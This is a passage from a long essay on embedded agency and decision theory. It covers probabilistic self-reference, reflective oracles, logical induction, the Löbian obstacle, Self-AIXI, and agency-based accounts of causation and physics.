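Most of the repairs to the five-and-ten problem keep a program from knowing what it will do. But the beliefs of an agent that is part of the world are also facts about the world. If Ted is 90 per cent sure that he will get up, we would expect him to be able to know that he is 90 per cent sure. For a program that reasons about its own probabilities, even this kind of self-knowledge can lead to a contradiction before the program has any choice to make.

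Consider the following sentence:

G: I give G a probability below 1/2.

The technique that lets a program copy its own text also lets us write G in the language of arithmetic, with a description of the agent's program in place of "I". Suppose the agent always knows exactly what probability it gives to a sentence and is certain of whatever follows from what it knows.

- If it gives G a probability below 1/2, it knows this, so it knows that G is true and gives it a probability of 1.
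- If it gives G a probability of 1/2 or more, it knows this too, so it knows that G is false and gives it a probability of 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent is possible. An agent that didn't know its own probabilities could avoid the contradiction, for example by giving G a probability of 0.3 without noticing that this makes G true.

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that an agent needs only a tiny amount of ignorance about itself to keep its beliefs consistent. They were looking for a way around Alfred Tarski's theorem that an expressive enough language can't define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes their conclusion that such a language can still contain its own "subjective probability" function. They require that if the agent's probability for a sentence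 lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does. The agent can then know its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* applies this to sentences like G. The agent can't give G a probability above 1/2, because it would be certain of having done so and would have to conclude that G is false. Nor can it give G a probability below 1/2, because it would then have to conclude that G is true. If it gives G exactly 1/2, it is certain that its probability is between 0.499 and 0.501 but uncertain whether it is below 1/2, so it can consistently remain undecided about G. (G is then false, since 1/2 is not below 1/2, but the agent can't know this.) In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky describes the same response to a version with 30 per cent. The agent thinks there is a 30 per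 cent chance that its probability is very slightly under 0.3, and a 70 per cent chance that it is very slightly over.

The proof that such beliefs exist uses a fixed-point theorem, like the argument for accurate announcements, but gives no way to compute them. The agent's beliefs about its own probabilities are accurate in the sense just described, but the agent would contradict itself if it became certain that they are always accurate in this sense.

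### An oracle that answers some questions at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses a similar idea for predicting what programs do. It begins with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the first will play heads and the second can predict this, the second will play tails. But if the first can predict that, it will play tails too. A halting oracle wouldn't help, because it makes ordinary programs predictable but not programs that use the oracle themselves.

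A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. Each question names a program that returns 0 or 1, together with a fraction *p*, and asks whether the program returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers no.
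- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random, with any odds.

A contrary program asks the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* were less than 1/2, the program would return 1 more than half of the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and *x* would be 1. If *x* were more than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no and *x* would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so *x* must be 1/2. The program then returns 1 exactly half of the time, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

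Answering one question consistently is easy, but the oracle has to answer infinitely many, and its answers affect the programs it is answering about. To show that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues start with an arbitrary list of answer probabilities. They work out how every program would behave if the oracle used that list, and which lists the rules would then allow. The oracle is consistent if the original list is among them. The deterministic device that switched from green to red at 1/2 had no accurate announcement because its response jumped over the fixed point. The oracle can answer at random, which fills in the jump. An infinite-dimensional version of a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani then guarantees a fixed point, which is a consistent list.

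We can answer a finite set of questions by solving a suitable game, provided we limit how often the programs may consult the oracle. The result for all questions together is weaker. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program could keep revising its guesses and eventually settle on the right answers, but might never be able to tell that it had settled.

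An agent can use the oracle to choose. Suppose that act 0 pays $20 and act 1 pays $15, and that the agent values these at 1 and 0.75. It writes a program that tosses a biased coin and returns 1 with probability

(value of act 1 − value of act 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

It then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The answer is no, so it does act 0 and gets $20. If the two acts had equal value, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle could choose for it. When two such agents play each other, they always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time.

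These agents can therefore predict each other's probabilities without contradiction, but they are no longer deterministic, because their unpredictability comes from the oracle's random answers. In a deterministic world, something the programs could not work out would have to replace those answers.

### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities as it runs. It needs neither an oracle nor a source of chance. An ideal probabilistic reasoner can't be uncertain about mathematical facts. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, it must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas a real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit should think it about 10 per cent likely. Similarly, a program that has access to its own code but hasn't had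 time to work out what the code returns should assign probabilities to the possible outputs.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30 per cent. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to its list of proven sentences. A trader is a program that takes the day's prices as input and outputs what to buy and sell. It exploits the market if the amount it might win grows without limit while the amount it might lose does not. A trader is efficient, roughly, if the time it needs to compute its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

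This condition has many consequences. Suppose a simple rule generates a new provable sentence every day, but the proofs are extremely long. If shares in these sentences stayed at 90 cents, a trader could buy one each day, wait for the proof, and make 10 cents every time. The prices must therefore approach $1, possibly long before the theorem prover reaches the proofs. Likewise, if nobody has an efficient way to guess the late digits of π, shares in "this digit is a 7" will end up costing about 10 cents.

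The market also prices sentences about itself. For each day *n*, let G*ₙ* be the sentence "the price of G*ₙ* on day *n* is below 50 cents".

| Price on day *n* | Is G*ₙ* true? | What a share is worth | What a trader should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | Yes | $1 | Buy |
| 70 cents | No | Nothing | Sell |

Traders who have learned the pattern push the price up if it is low and down if it is high. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price gets closer to 50 cents until no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents it will fall on. They compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "At ten tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent." If you become confident that you will, you have a reason to doubt the claim, and if you become confident that you won't, you have a reason to believe it. By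 ten o'clock, your probability should be very close to 80 per cent.

For less paradoxical sentences, the inductor learns its own beliefs about as well as we would hope. If the probabilities it assigns to a simply generated sequence of sentences always lie between 0.6 and 0.7, it becomes almost certain that they do. As in the 2013 result, its self-knowledge can be as precise as we like, but not exact.

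Unlike the 2013 result, this one includes a program. Each day the program examines how the traders would respond to any prices it might set, and searches for prices at which they can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the traders respond continuously, without sudden jumps. To deal with infinitely many possible traders, the program gives each a budget and combines them into one.

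Garrabrant and colleagues call the result theoretically interesting but impractical. The program uses its resources very inefficiently. Most of the guarantees concern what happens eventually, so they don't prevent the program from being badly wrong about a given sentence on a given day, including a sentence about what it will do later that day.

### Why accurate beliefs are not enough to choose

Neither theory gives an agent a way to work out what would follow from acts it won't perform. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that their agent already has a program describing the result of each act. In the example with $20 and $15, that program is easy to write. The agents in the five-and-ten problem go wrong because they have to derive such a program from a description of a world that contains them. A reflective oracle helps an agent predict other agents once the agent has such a program, but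 the oracle doesn't supply the program.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of logical induction, say that a logical inductor is not a decision-making algorithm and that it is unclear whether it has good beliefs about counterpossibles. Those beliefs may be poor because traders in the inductor's market can't reliably profit from correcting them. Suppose that a program never takes the $10. Shares in "I take the $10 and get 10" and "I take the $10 and get nothing" are then both worthless, so a trader who knows that the first is the better guess can't make steady money from this knowledge.

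A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives a precise example for the beliefs that Christiano and colleagues described. Let H be the sentence "I give H a probability below 0.1". The agent can do either of two acts:

- Act A pays 10 if H is false and nothing if H is true.
- Act B pays 5.

The agent has to give H a probability of 0.1, so act A should be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. But the agent can also be certain that it will do B and believe that H would probably be true if it did A. It then values A at less than 5, so it does B, as it was certain it would. All of its beliefs satisfy the consistency conditions, yet it makes the same sort of mistake as the program that takes the $5. The commenter tentatively concludes that choosing well requires some further condition on the agent's beliefs. Another commenter who had tried to use the theory for decisions reports similar trouble.

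### Can an agent prove that its later reasoning is sound?

The person in the toxin puzzle couldn't rely on herself to drink the toxin, because she knew how she would reason in the afternoon. A program can have trouble relying on its later reasoning even if nothing is wrong with that reasoning.

Suppose that a program can hand over control to a successor with more time to think. The successor will press a button only if it has proved, in Peano Arithmetic (PA), that pressing it is safe. Before handing over, the program wants to prove, also in PA, that the successor will press only safe buttons. For each button, it therefore needs to prove the following:

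If PA proves that this button is safe, then this button is safe.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if PA proves that this button is safe, then it is safe" only for buttons that it can prove safe anyway. The program would have to find a proof for every button itself, so there would be little point in having a successor that can think for longer. The same argument applies if the successor is the program itself tomorrow.

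The program could use a stronger system that includes an axiom stating that whatever PA proves is true. It could then approve a successor that uses PA, but that successor couldn't approve another one as strong as itself. Yudkowsky describes this as the system getting weaker with each generation. Demski and Garrabrant call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle and say it prevents an agent from consistently trusting reasoners more powerful than itself. The theorem prevents the program from proving in general that its successor won't make a mistake, but it gives the program no reason to think the successor will make one.

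Logical inductors trust their later selves in a different way, through probabilities. The probability an inductor gives a sentence today comes to match the probability it expects, on average, to give it later. If it knew it would be 70 per cent confident next week, it would already be about 70 per cent confident now. But matching probabilities aren't enough for trust. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 1/2 and expects its later self to discover the truth, then give the sentence 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The reasoner's expected later probability is still 1/2, even though it thinks its later self will be completely wrong.

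They therefore prove a stronger result. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95 per cent confident of a sentence, then on that supposition it is at least 95 per cent confident now. This holds only roughly because of sentences like G. For example, let L be "I will later give L a probability below 1/2". If the inductor supposes that it will later give L at least 1/2, it can infer that L is false, so it should not defer to its later self. The theorem avoids this problem by having the inductor suppose only approximately what its later probability will be.

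A logical inductor also comes to trust PA to a limited extent. Assuming that PA is consistent, the inductor learns to expect that nobody will find a contradiction within any number of steps that a program could specify in advance, however large. But it never becomes certain that PA is consistent. This seems reasonable, and probably close to the attitude of most mathematicians. But it isn't enough for the program with the buttons, because a successor that is very likely to be right about each button could still eventually press an unsafe one.

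### An agent that predicts its own acts

The agents described so far have beliefs about their own beliefs, but an agent could also learn about itself by watching what it does. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which learns this way. It is a version of AIXI, the ideal learner that considers every computable environment. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), AIXI plans over all the sequences of actions it might perform, while Self-AIXI predicts its own future behavior and works out what each present action is worth if that prediction is right.

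To make these predictions, Self-AIXI keeps a weighted collection of policies, which are rules for choosing an act given what has happened so far. It chooses the act with the highest predicted value, and after each act it gives more weight to the policies that predicted it. Self-AIXI thus resembles the sophisticated planner who asks what he will really do when the book arrives. Self-AIXI's probabilities for its later acts affect its choice, but it doesn't use the probability of the act it is choosing now, so Levi could accept much of the procedure.

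Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), their result depends crucially on Self-AIXI's own policy being in its collection of policies. Game theorists call this condition the grain-of-truth property. Without it, Self-AIXI's predictions of itself may never become accurate. The condition is hard to satisfy because Self-AIXI's policy depends on a calculation over the whole collection, which can make it more complicated than any policy in the collection.

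A reflective oracle can solve this problem, since it lets a policy consult predictions about a collection that includes the policy itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces an alternative, the "reflective universal inductor". *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* constructs a suitable collection for games between several agents and shows that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. But all the players must use the same reflective oracle, which the paper acknowledges is a serious weakness. There are many such oracles, and it is hard to see why agents who had never met would share one.

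Even with its own policy in the collection, Self-AIXI may never see itself do the things it needs to learn about. Suppose, using Professor Procrastinate's numbers, that it starts out believing it has only a 10 per cent chance of writing the review if it accepts. Accepting then seems to be worth 1 and declining 5, so it declines every invitation. But it always does what it judges best at the time, so if it accepted and the book arrived, it would write the review and get 10. Its forecast is wrong, but it never finds out because the forecast leads it to decline.

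*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repeats Wyeth's criticism that Catt and colleagues' proof relied on unjustified assumptions. It suggests epsilon-exploration as a remedy, which means Self-AIXI occasionally acts at random. With this change, the proof no longer needs those assumptions, and Self-AIXI's performance eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible. In the example, Self-AIXI would sometimes accept by chance, see itself write the review, and start accepting on purpose once its forecast rose above 50 per cent. The real professor wouldn't benefit, because when the book arrives he doesn't do what he judged best.

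The remedy has the usual drawbacks of exploration. Also, if Self-AIXI considers every computable environment, as AIXI does, no program can carry out its calculations.

### The prize and the frog

Self-AIXI models its policy and its environment separately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore classes it as a "decoupled" agent, one that has beliefs about itself but does not treat itself as part of the world. A more fully embedded agent would use one model for both, but it could then wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about everything else.

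Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A system learns from records of the expert's choices, without being told how the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

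Now the system has to choose a box itself. It imitates the expert by picking at random, and suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this as it would treat the expert's choice, it reasons as follows:

- If the prize is in box 1, the probability of choosing box 1 is 1.
- If the prize is in box 2, the probability of choosing box 1 is 0.
- So the prize is certainly in box 1.

The system would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. The real probability is 1/2, because the system didn't know where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues think that language models, which generate text by predicting it, can make the same mistake. They imagine a fast-food system that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own statement as evidence that they are.

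Their solution is to treat the system's own acts as interventions. As in the diagrams that causal decision theorists use, we cut the act off from its usual causes before working out what follows from it. Choosing box 1 then leaves the probability of the prize's being there at 1/2. The system can still learn from what it finds when it opens the box. They conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". (They mention a possible parallel in the brain, which seems to send its sensory system a copy of each command to the muscles. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.)

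To do this, the system has to know what causes what. Suppose that whoever opens a box makes the prize appear in it. The records of the expert's choices would look the same, but the system would be right to expect a prize in any box it opened. It can't tell the two situations apart just by finding patterns in those records.

I don't think the example counts against evidential decision theory. The system goes wrong by applying a pattern in the expert's choices to its own, although it lacks the knowledge that produced the pattern. An evidential theorist who knew that she was picking at random wouldn't treat her pick as evidence about the prize. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor has studied the person who is choosing, so her choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box. Causal theorists don't deny that she has this evidence, but they say she should ignore it when she decides.

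The rule that an agent can't learn from its own acts is too strict for an agent whose world contains copies or good predictors of it. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, a program that treated its decision to cooperate purely as an intervention on itself would not learn from that decision that the other program will cooperate too.

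## Can physics be described from the standpoint of an agent who chooses?

Drescher, McCarthy and the researchers who study embedded agents start with a world that runs by fixed rules and ask how something in it can choose. Some philosophers instead start with someone who is choosing and ask how to understand causes, laws and even physics from her point of view.

### Two standpoints on one act

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that a being that can act only "under the idea of freedom" is, for practical purposes, really free. He thought such a being is still subject to the laws of nature, and that if we knew enough about a person's mind and circumstances, we could calculate her actions as reliably as an eclipse. But while she is deciding what to do, she can't regard her judgement as the effect of an outside impulse, because then she would not think of it as her own.

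Christine Korsgaard, a present-day Kantian, imagines that you know a device in your brain will program everything you do today. The device works through your thoughts rather than moving your limbs against your will. Guessing what it will make you do won't help you decide. To act at all, you have to ignore the device and decide as if you were free. You still have a reason to think carefully because the device works through your judgement, whereas Betty's judgement is useless to her in Cohen's example because neuroscientists make her press a button whatever she judges best.

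Hilary Bok developed the Kantian idea into a distinction between theoretical and practical reasoning about the same event, similar to that between forecasting and deliberating. The next day, Ted can explain what caused him to get up, but he could not learn from even a complete causal explanation whether the beer was worth it. While he is still on the sofa, he needs to know which acts he would perform if he chose them. Bok counts these acts as his alternatives even if determinism is true.

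These arguments concern what a person has to assume while she decides, and people sometimes have to assume things that are false. A chess player in a lost position may have to play as if her opponent will overlook a threat, since she has no other chance. It also matters what "freedom" means. If Ted has to suppose that nothing before his decision settles it, the practical standpoint contradicts determinism, and calling it a standpoint doesn't remove the contradiction. If he has to suppose only that he will do whatever he judges best, he is assuming roughly what Pereboom's efficacy condition requires, and a determinist can agree with him. Bok's alternatives require only this weaker assumption.

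### Why do agents need causes?

Bertrand Russell argued in 1912 that physics has no use for causes. Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, illustrates Russell's point with a billiard ball that hits another and sends it rolling. We call the collision a cause, but the collision and the laws of motion don't entail that the second ball will roll. The entailment also requires the rest of the system's state, including the absence of any third ball in the way. The laws also work in both directions of time, so the whole later state entails the earlier one just as strictly.

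According to *Causation, perspective and agency*, Nancy Cartwright accepted that physics doesn't contain causes, but replied that people can't do without them, because someone choosing between acts needs to know which would be an effective way of getting what they want.

Some philosophers have used this need to explain what causes are. Fernandes quotes Huw Price's 1991 definition. Slightly simplified, A causes B if and only if ensuring A would be an effective way for a free agent to get B, supposing that B was what she wanted most. The definition is meant to handle cases where one event is a sign of another but doesn't cause it. In *The practical arrow*, Price gives the example of a woman in Berlin whose choice of a particular doughnut is a sign that she grew up there. An admirer who doesn't know where she comes from might hope that she picks it. But even if she had forgotten where she grew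 up, it would make no sense for her to pick it in order to have grown up in Berlin, because choosing it for that reason would break the usual connection between which doughnut someone picks and where they grew up.

Price finds the idea in Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". Ramsey meant that other people can treat Ted's choice as a sign of what happened earlier, but while Ted is choosing, he treats it as relevant only to what comes next.

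Knowing a lot about oneself is not enough for this standpoint. Price imagines the angels from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire* each sitting on one Berliner's shoulder and trying to predict that person's behaviour. The angels have no wishes about what happens, and they are only watching, even if their predictions disturb the Berliners. A mind could stand in the same relation to its own body. It could predict that the body would leave footprints if it crossed a sandy beach, but the mind could not cross the beach in order to leave them. A logical inductor is in much the same position.

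Price (2005), in *Causal Perspectivalism*, accepts that this makes causation depend partly on the people who talk about it. Creatures in a different situation would apply the concept of cause to different things. Fernandes wants to keep the connection with deliberation but make causes objective, and proposes that

A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B.

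Deliberation is "proper" if it meets three conditions:

- The agent's deciding on an option is good evidence that the option will come about.
- Her evidence leaves open which option she will decide on.
- Her evidence leaves open whether she will get the result she wants.

Suppose Tamsin always decides to take her umbrella when she sees rain. Her decision is then good evidence of rain, but taking an umbrella doesn't cause rain. The last condition gives the right answer, because once Tamsin has seen the rain, her evidence no longer leaves open whether it is raining. Her evidence still leaves open whether she will stay dry, and her decision to take the umbrella is good evidence that she will, so taking it is a cause of her staying dry.

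Anyone who hears of Tamsin's decision can also use this evidence to infer that she will stay dry. Fernandes suggests that such evidence could come from physics. For example, if gas has spread through part of a box, the laws and a standard assumption about probabilities imply that it will very probably spread further.

Critics of agency accounts, including Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, object that the definitions are circular, because "ensuring" something already means causing it. Fernandes seems to answer this objection by describing deliberation in terms of evidence instead. But the definition still relies on a counterfactual, because it depends on what a decision *would* be evidence for if someone made it, and counterfactuals were already the hardest part of Ted's problem. Fernandes complains that Lewis never explained why anyone should care about the particular counterfactuals his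 theory picks out. For example, if a man claims that he would float if he jumped out of a window, we want to tell him more than that he is using the wrong standard of similarity between worlds.

### Laws that an agent could refute

Jessica Taylor, who proposed the two alternatives to logical counterfactuals, extends this approach from causes to physics as a whole. Decision theorists usually start with physics, use it to predict the results of each act, and then define an agent as something that picks the act with the best results. Taylor reverses this order, starting with an agent that observes, thinks and acts, without defining these abilities in physical terms. Taylor then explains consequences in terms of the agent's acts, and physics in terms of consequences.

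The connection with physics is Karl Popper's idea that a scientific hypothesis must be one that some observation could refute. Taylor adds that somebody has to be able to make the observation. So, as far as we can state the meaning of a law precisely, we do it by describing what an agent could do to refute it. Taylor applies this test to several statements:

| Statement | How the agent could refute it |
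|---|---|
| "I will take action A." | Take any other action. |
| "I will take action f()", where f is a program the agent can run | Run f, then take any other action. |
| "If I take action A, I will immediately observe O." | Take action A and observe something else. |
| "If someone strikes the match, it will light." | Strike the match and see that it doesn't light. |

The agent can refute "I will take action f()" whenever it likes, as Ismael's contrary device refutes any prediction revealed to it. Taylor concludes that the statement can't be a law. But the agent can refute the claim about the match only if the match fails to light. An agent that couldn't strike the match couldn't refute this claim, so causation here depends on what agents can do.

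Taylor treats gravity in the same way. An agent can choose the height from which to drop an object, and can then read a camera's record of the fall in whole millimetres. If gravity is constant, an object dropped from height h will be at height h − ½gt² after t seconds, where g is about 9.81 metres per second squared. If the agent chooses 2,000 millimetres, the reading after half a second should be 774. If the camera works, a different reading would refute the law. But the agent can test the law only for heights it can choose, so it can't refute the claim that gravity works this way everywhere.

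Taylor claims to have disproved only a crude form of determinism, in which a known function that the agent can compute necessarily determines its act. One reader objected that determinists believe only that some function determines the act. They don't require anyone to know the function, and they allow that the universe may be the only computer able to run it.

There is another reason the argument doesn't count against ordinary determinism. A determinist thinks that "Ted will get up" follows from the laws of nature *together with the past*, not that it is itself a law. Ted's power to stay put shows that there is no law about his getting up, but she never claimed there was one.

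### "I run on this computer"

The more interesting case is an agent that wonders whether it is itself part of the physical world. Suppose that it suspects it runs on a computer, C, which has a camera and a motor and keeps a full record of what it has received and done. Taylor says that the agent could refute "I effectively run on C" in either of two ways:

- It follows some policy, and at some time t it observes one thing while C observes another.
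- It follows some policy, and at some time t it does one thing while C does another.

The agent can check C's record afterwards. The hypothesis is true only if the two would match whatever policy the agent followed. An agent can effectively run on several computers at once, which allows for exact copies.

Unlike the earlier claims, this is not one the agent can refute at will. To refute it, the agent would have to simulate C, find out what C does at time t, and do something else. But by the time the agent has simulated C's first t steps, time t has already passed. Taylor argues that the agent can't know its act before performing it, and so can't contradict it. The argument relies on the limits of self-prediction, and Taylor accepts that if free will and determinism are compatible, this is because of what the agent can't know.

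A much faster computer outside could simulate C and announce the result before C acts. Taylor replies that C would then receive the announcement as an observation, which might affect what C does. The reply resembles MacKay's argument about porridge and prunes, and it fails in the same way if C would take the $10 bill whatever anyone told it. In that case, the agent can know its act in advance. It could still refute the announcement "at will", but it runs on C, and C is going to take the $10. These claims are consistent only if "could" means that the agent would take the $5 if it judged that best, which a determinist can also say.

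Taylor later expressed the idea in linear logic, in which using a premise can use it up, as paying a dollar for a candy bar uses up the dollar. In this version of the five-and-ten problem, the agent can infer what its program returns from the fact that it has taken a bill, but it can't infer which bill it will take from its program. Both acts therefore remain available in its planning. Taylor notes that this fails if the program has to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could then run it for that long and learn what it was going to do. Real deciders usually do have deadlines, so for them the account has to rely on the agent's being too slow to finish the calculation. (The exercise also moved Taylor towards the view that there is no fact about what would have followed from the act not taken, and away from the idea that the code would have been different.)

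Taylor also considers a problem like Kim's exclusion argument. If the agent runs on C, both the agent's act and C's act seem to cause the same change in the world. To test what C's act causes, the agent would have to interfere with it, perhaps by building a circuit that overrides C's output at time t. If it builds the circuit, that earlier decision causes the change, and its decision at t makes no difference. If it doesn't, its decision at t causes the change. The agent can't both build the circuit and not build it, so the two causes never conflict. But this test doesn't show whether the decision does anything that the physical state doesn't already do, which was Kim's question.

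### The view from nowhere

Taylor contrasts this account with Drescher's, which describes a choice machine from the outside. Drescher treats it as something whose acts make sense as means to its goals. Taylor describes agency from the inside and denies that the future is already determined from the agent's point of view. The picture of all history laid out at once is a "view from nowhere", which no agent in the universe could have. Taylor doesn't expect the disagreement to affect the result of any experiment.

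Taylor is right that nobody can stand outside history and look at it, but that doesn't show that a description of all history is false. The centre of the sun has a temperature even though nobody can look at it.

### Does the account explain agency or assume it?

Taylor's account assumes that the agent has free will, as Taylor acknowledges at the outset. The defence is that a theory of decisions needs this assumption, because scoring every possible act is useless if the agent can't choose between them. One reader suggested that the agent need only *model* the situation as though it had free will. Similarly, someone can round the numbers in a calculation without believing that they are whole. This suggestion resembles Korsgaard's advice about the device in your brain, and it seems to be all that a theory of decisions requires.

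Taylor's other defence is that physics depends on agency because science does. Scientists have to carry out tests, so we can't explain why anyone should believe in physics without mentioning people who act. *Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics* objects that people in a deterministic universe can refute theories too. They can drop two different weights, see them land together, and conclude that heavier things don't fall faster.

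Taylor replies that two theories really differ only if they would make different predictions in some possible situation. If one theory implies that all swans are white and another that there are black swans in a certain lake, a scientist can decide between them by choosing to look in the lake. The critic accepts this but thinks that it requires counterfactuals, not agency. "If I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false" doesn't imply that I could have run the experiment. Taylor considers the two claims roughly equivalent. The critic disagrees, because a determinist who believes that nobody could have run the experiment can still accept the conditional.

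The critic seems right about this, since astronomers can work out what would refute a theory about a star they will never visit. But the critic doesn't explain what makes such a counterfactual true, and thinks that counterfactuals may make sense only in terms of other counterfactuals. So starting from the agent still leaves the problem of what would have followed from a different act.

Taylor also says that the account may contain paradoxes and that she has not shown it to be consistent. She has since described it as underspecified or problematic in places.

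### Volcanoes, other agents and predictors

Nobody decides whether a volcano erupts, and for billions of years after the Big Bang there were probably no agents at all. Fernandes deals with such cases by making the definition of causation conditional. An eruption caused an ash cloud if an agent's deciding on the eruption *would* have been good evidence of the cloud. It is hard to say what this means, though, without already knowing what eruptions cause. Menzies and Price suggested that an earthquake resembles laboratory models that people can manipulate. But a model is a good guide only if it resembles the real earthquake in the respects that matter causally.

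Taylor could treat claims about the distant past as claims about what an agent could find now, for example in old rocks or starlight. This explains how we test such claims, but most people take them to be about the past itself. Taylor lets the agent believe in things it can't test, but the account then explains less about what those beliefs mean.

The account also has difficulty with other agents. Taylor calls it "near-solipsistic" because it contains only one agent, and leaves it to later work to define what it means for others to exist. Ted can refute "Ted will get up" at will but his wife can't, so the statement has a different status for each of them, even though it describes the same action. One commenter worried that a relativist can escape any contradiction by saying that a claim holds for one person and its opposite for another. Taylor answered that special relativity makes position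 and velocity relative and can still be refuted. But Taylor's account doesn't yet have anything like relativity's exact rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's.

A perfect predictor makes this problem worse. Suppose one wrote down this morning that Ted will get up, and locked the note in a safe. If "open" means that Ted's knowledge doesn't settle what he will do, then his choice is open for him but not for the predictor, and Drescher could agree. If it means that nothing at all settles the choice, it is hard to see how the predictor could have been certain. Taylor can't dismiss the note as part of a view from nowhere, because Ted can open the safe tomorrow and read it.

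### What a physicalist can accept

Someone who thinks physics comes first can agree with much of this. Scientists do learn the laws by experimenting, and an agent can believe it runs on a particular computer while it considers several acts. But the order in which we learn things need not be the order in which they explain each other. For example, people learn about light mainly by using their eyes, but physicists still explain eyes in terms of light.

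She can also accept that people have the concept of a cause because they act. *How do causes depend on us* (Ismael, 2015) distinguishes different ways concepts can depend on their users. For example, creatures that never ate anything would have no use for the concept of poison, but whether arsenic would kill someone who swallowed it depends on chemistry.

The direction of causation is a harder test. Price and Weslake (2009), in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, think the best explanation of why causes come before their effects begins with the fact that people deliberate about the future and not the past. Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*, begins instead with thermodynamics. The universe started in a state of very low entropy, meaning roughly that it was highly ordered. Given that start, the large-scale state of the world now already contains the evidence about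 the past that an act could otherwise provide. Interfering with something now therefore changes what we should expect later but not what we should believe about earlier events.

Price objects that an explanation of this kind is incomplete unless it includes agents' own orientation in time. A physicalist can accept this, because that orientation is a fact about how brains and memories work. Fernandes traces the orientation to entropy too. On that account, people care about causes because they deliberate, and physics explains why they deliberate about the future.

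This also bears on Ted's fear that the world of 1900 forces him to get up. *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* argues that such fears rest on an idea of causes that science has undermined. If the basic laws work in both directions in time, the complete state of the world tonight entails its state in 1900 just as strictly as its state in 1900 entails tonight's, yet nobody concludes that tonight forces 1900 to have been the way it was.

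An account that takes agency as basic doesn't explain why physical changes affect an agent's power to choose and act. Ted's legs may go numb, or four beers may make him a worse judge of whether he wants a fifth. Taylor's agent could discover by experiment that such things happen. A physicalist can also explain the effect of the beer, because alcohol acts on the brain that does the choosing.
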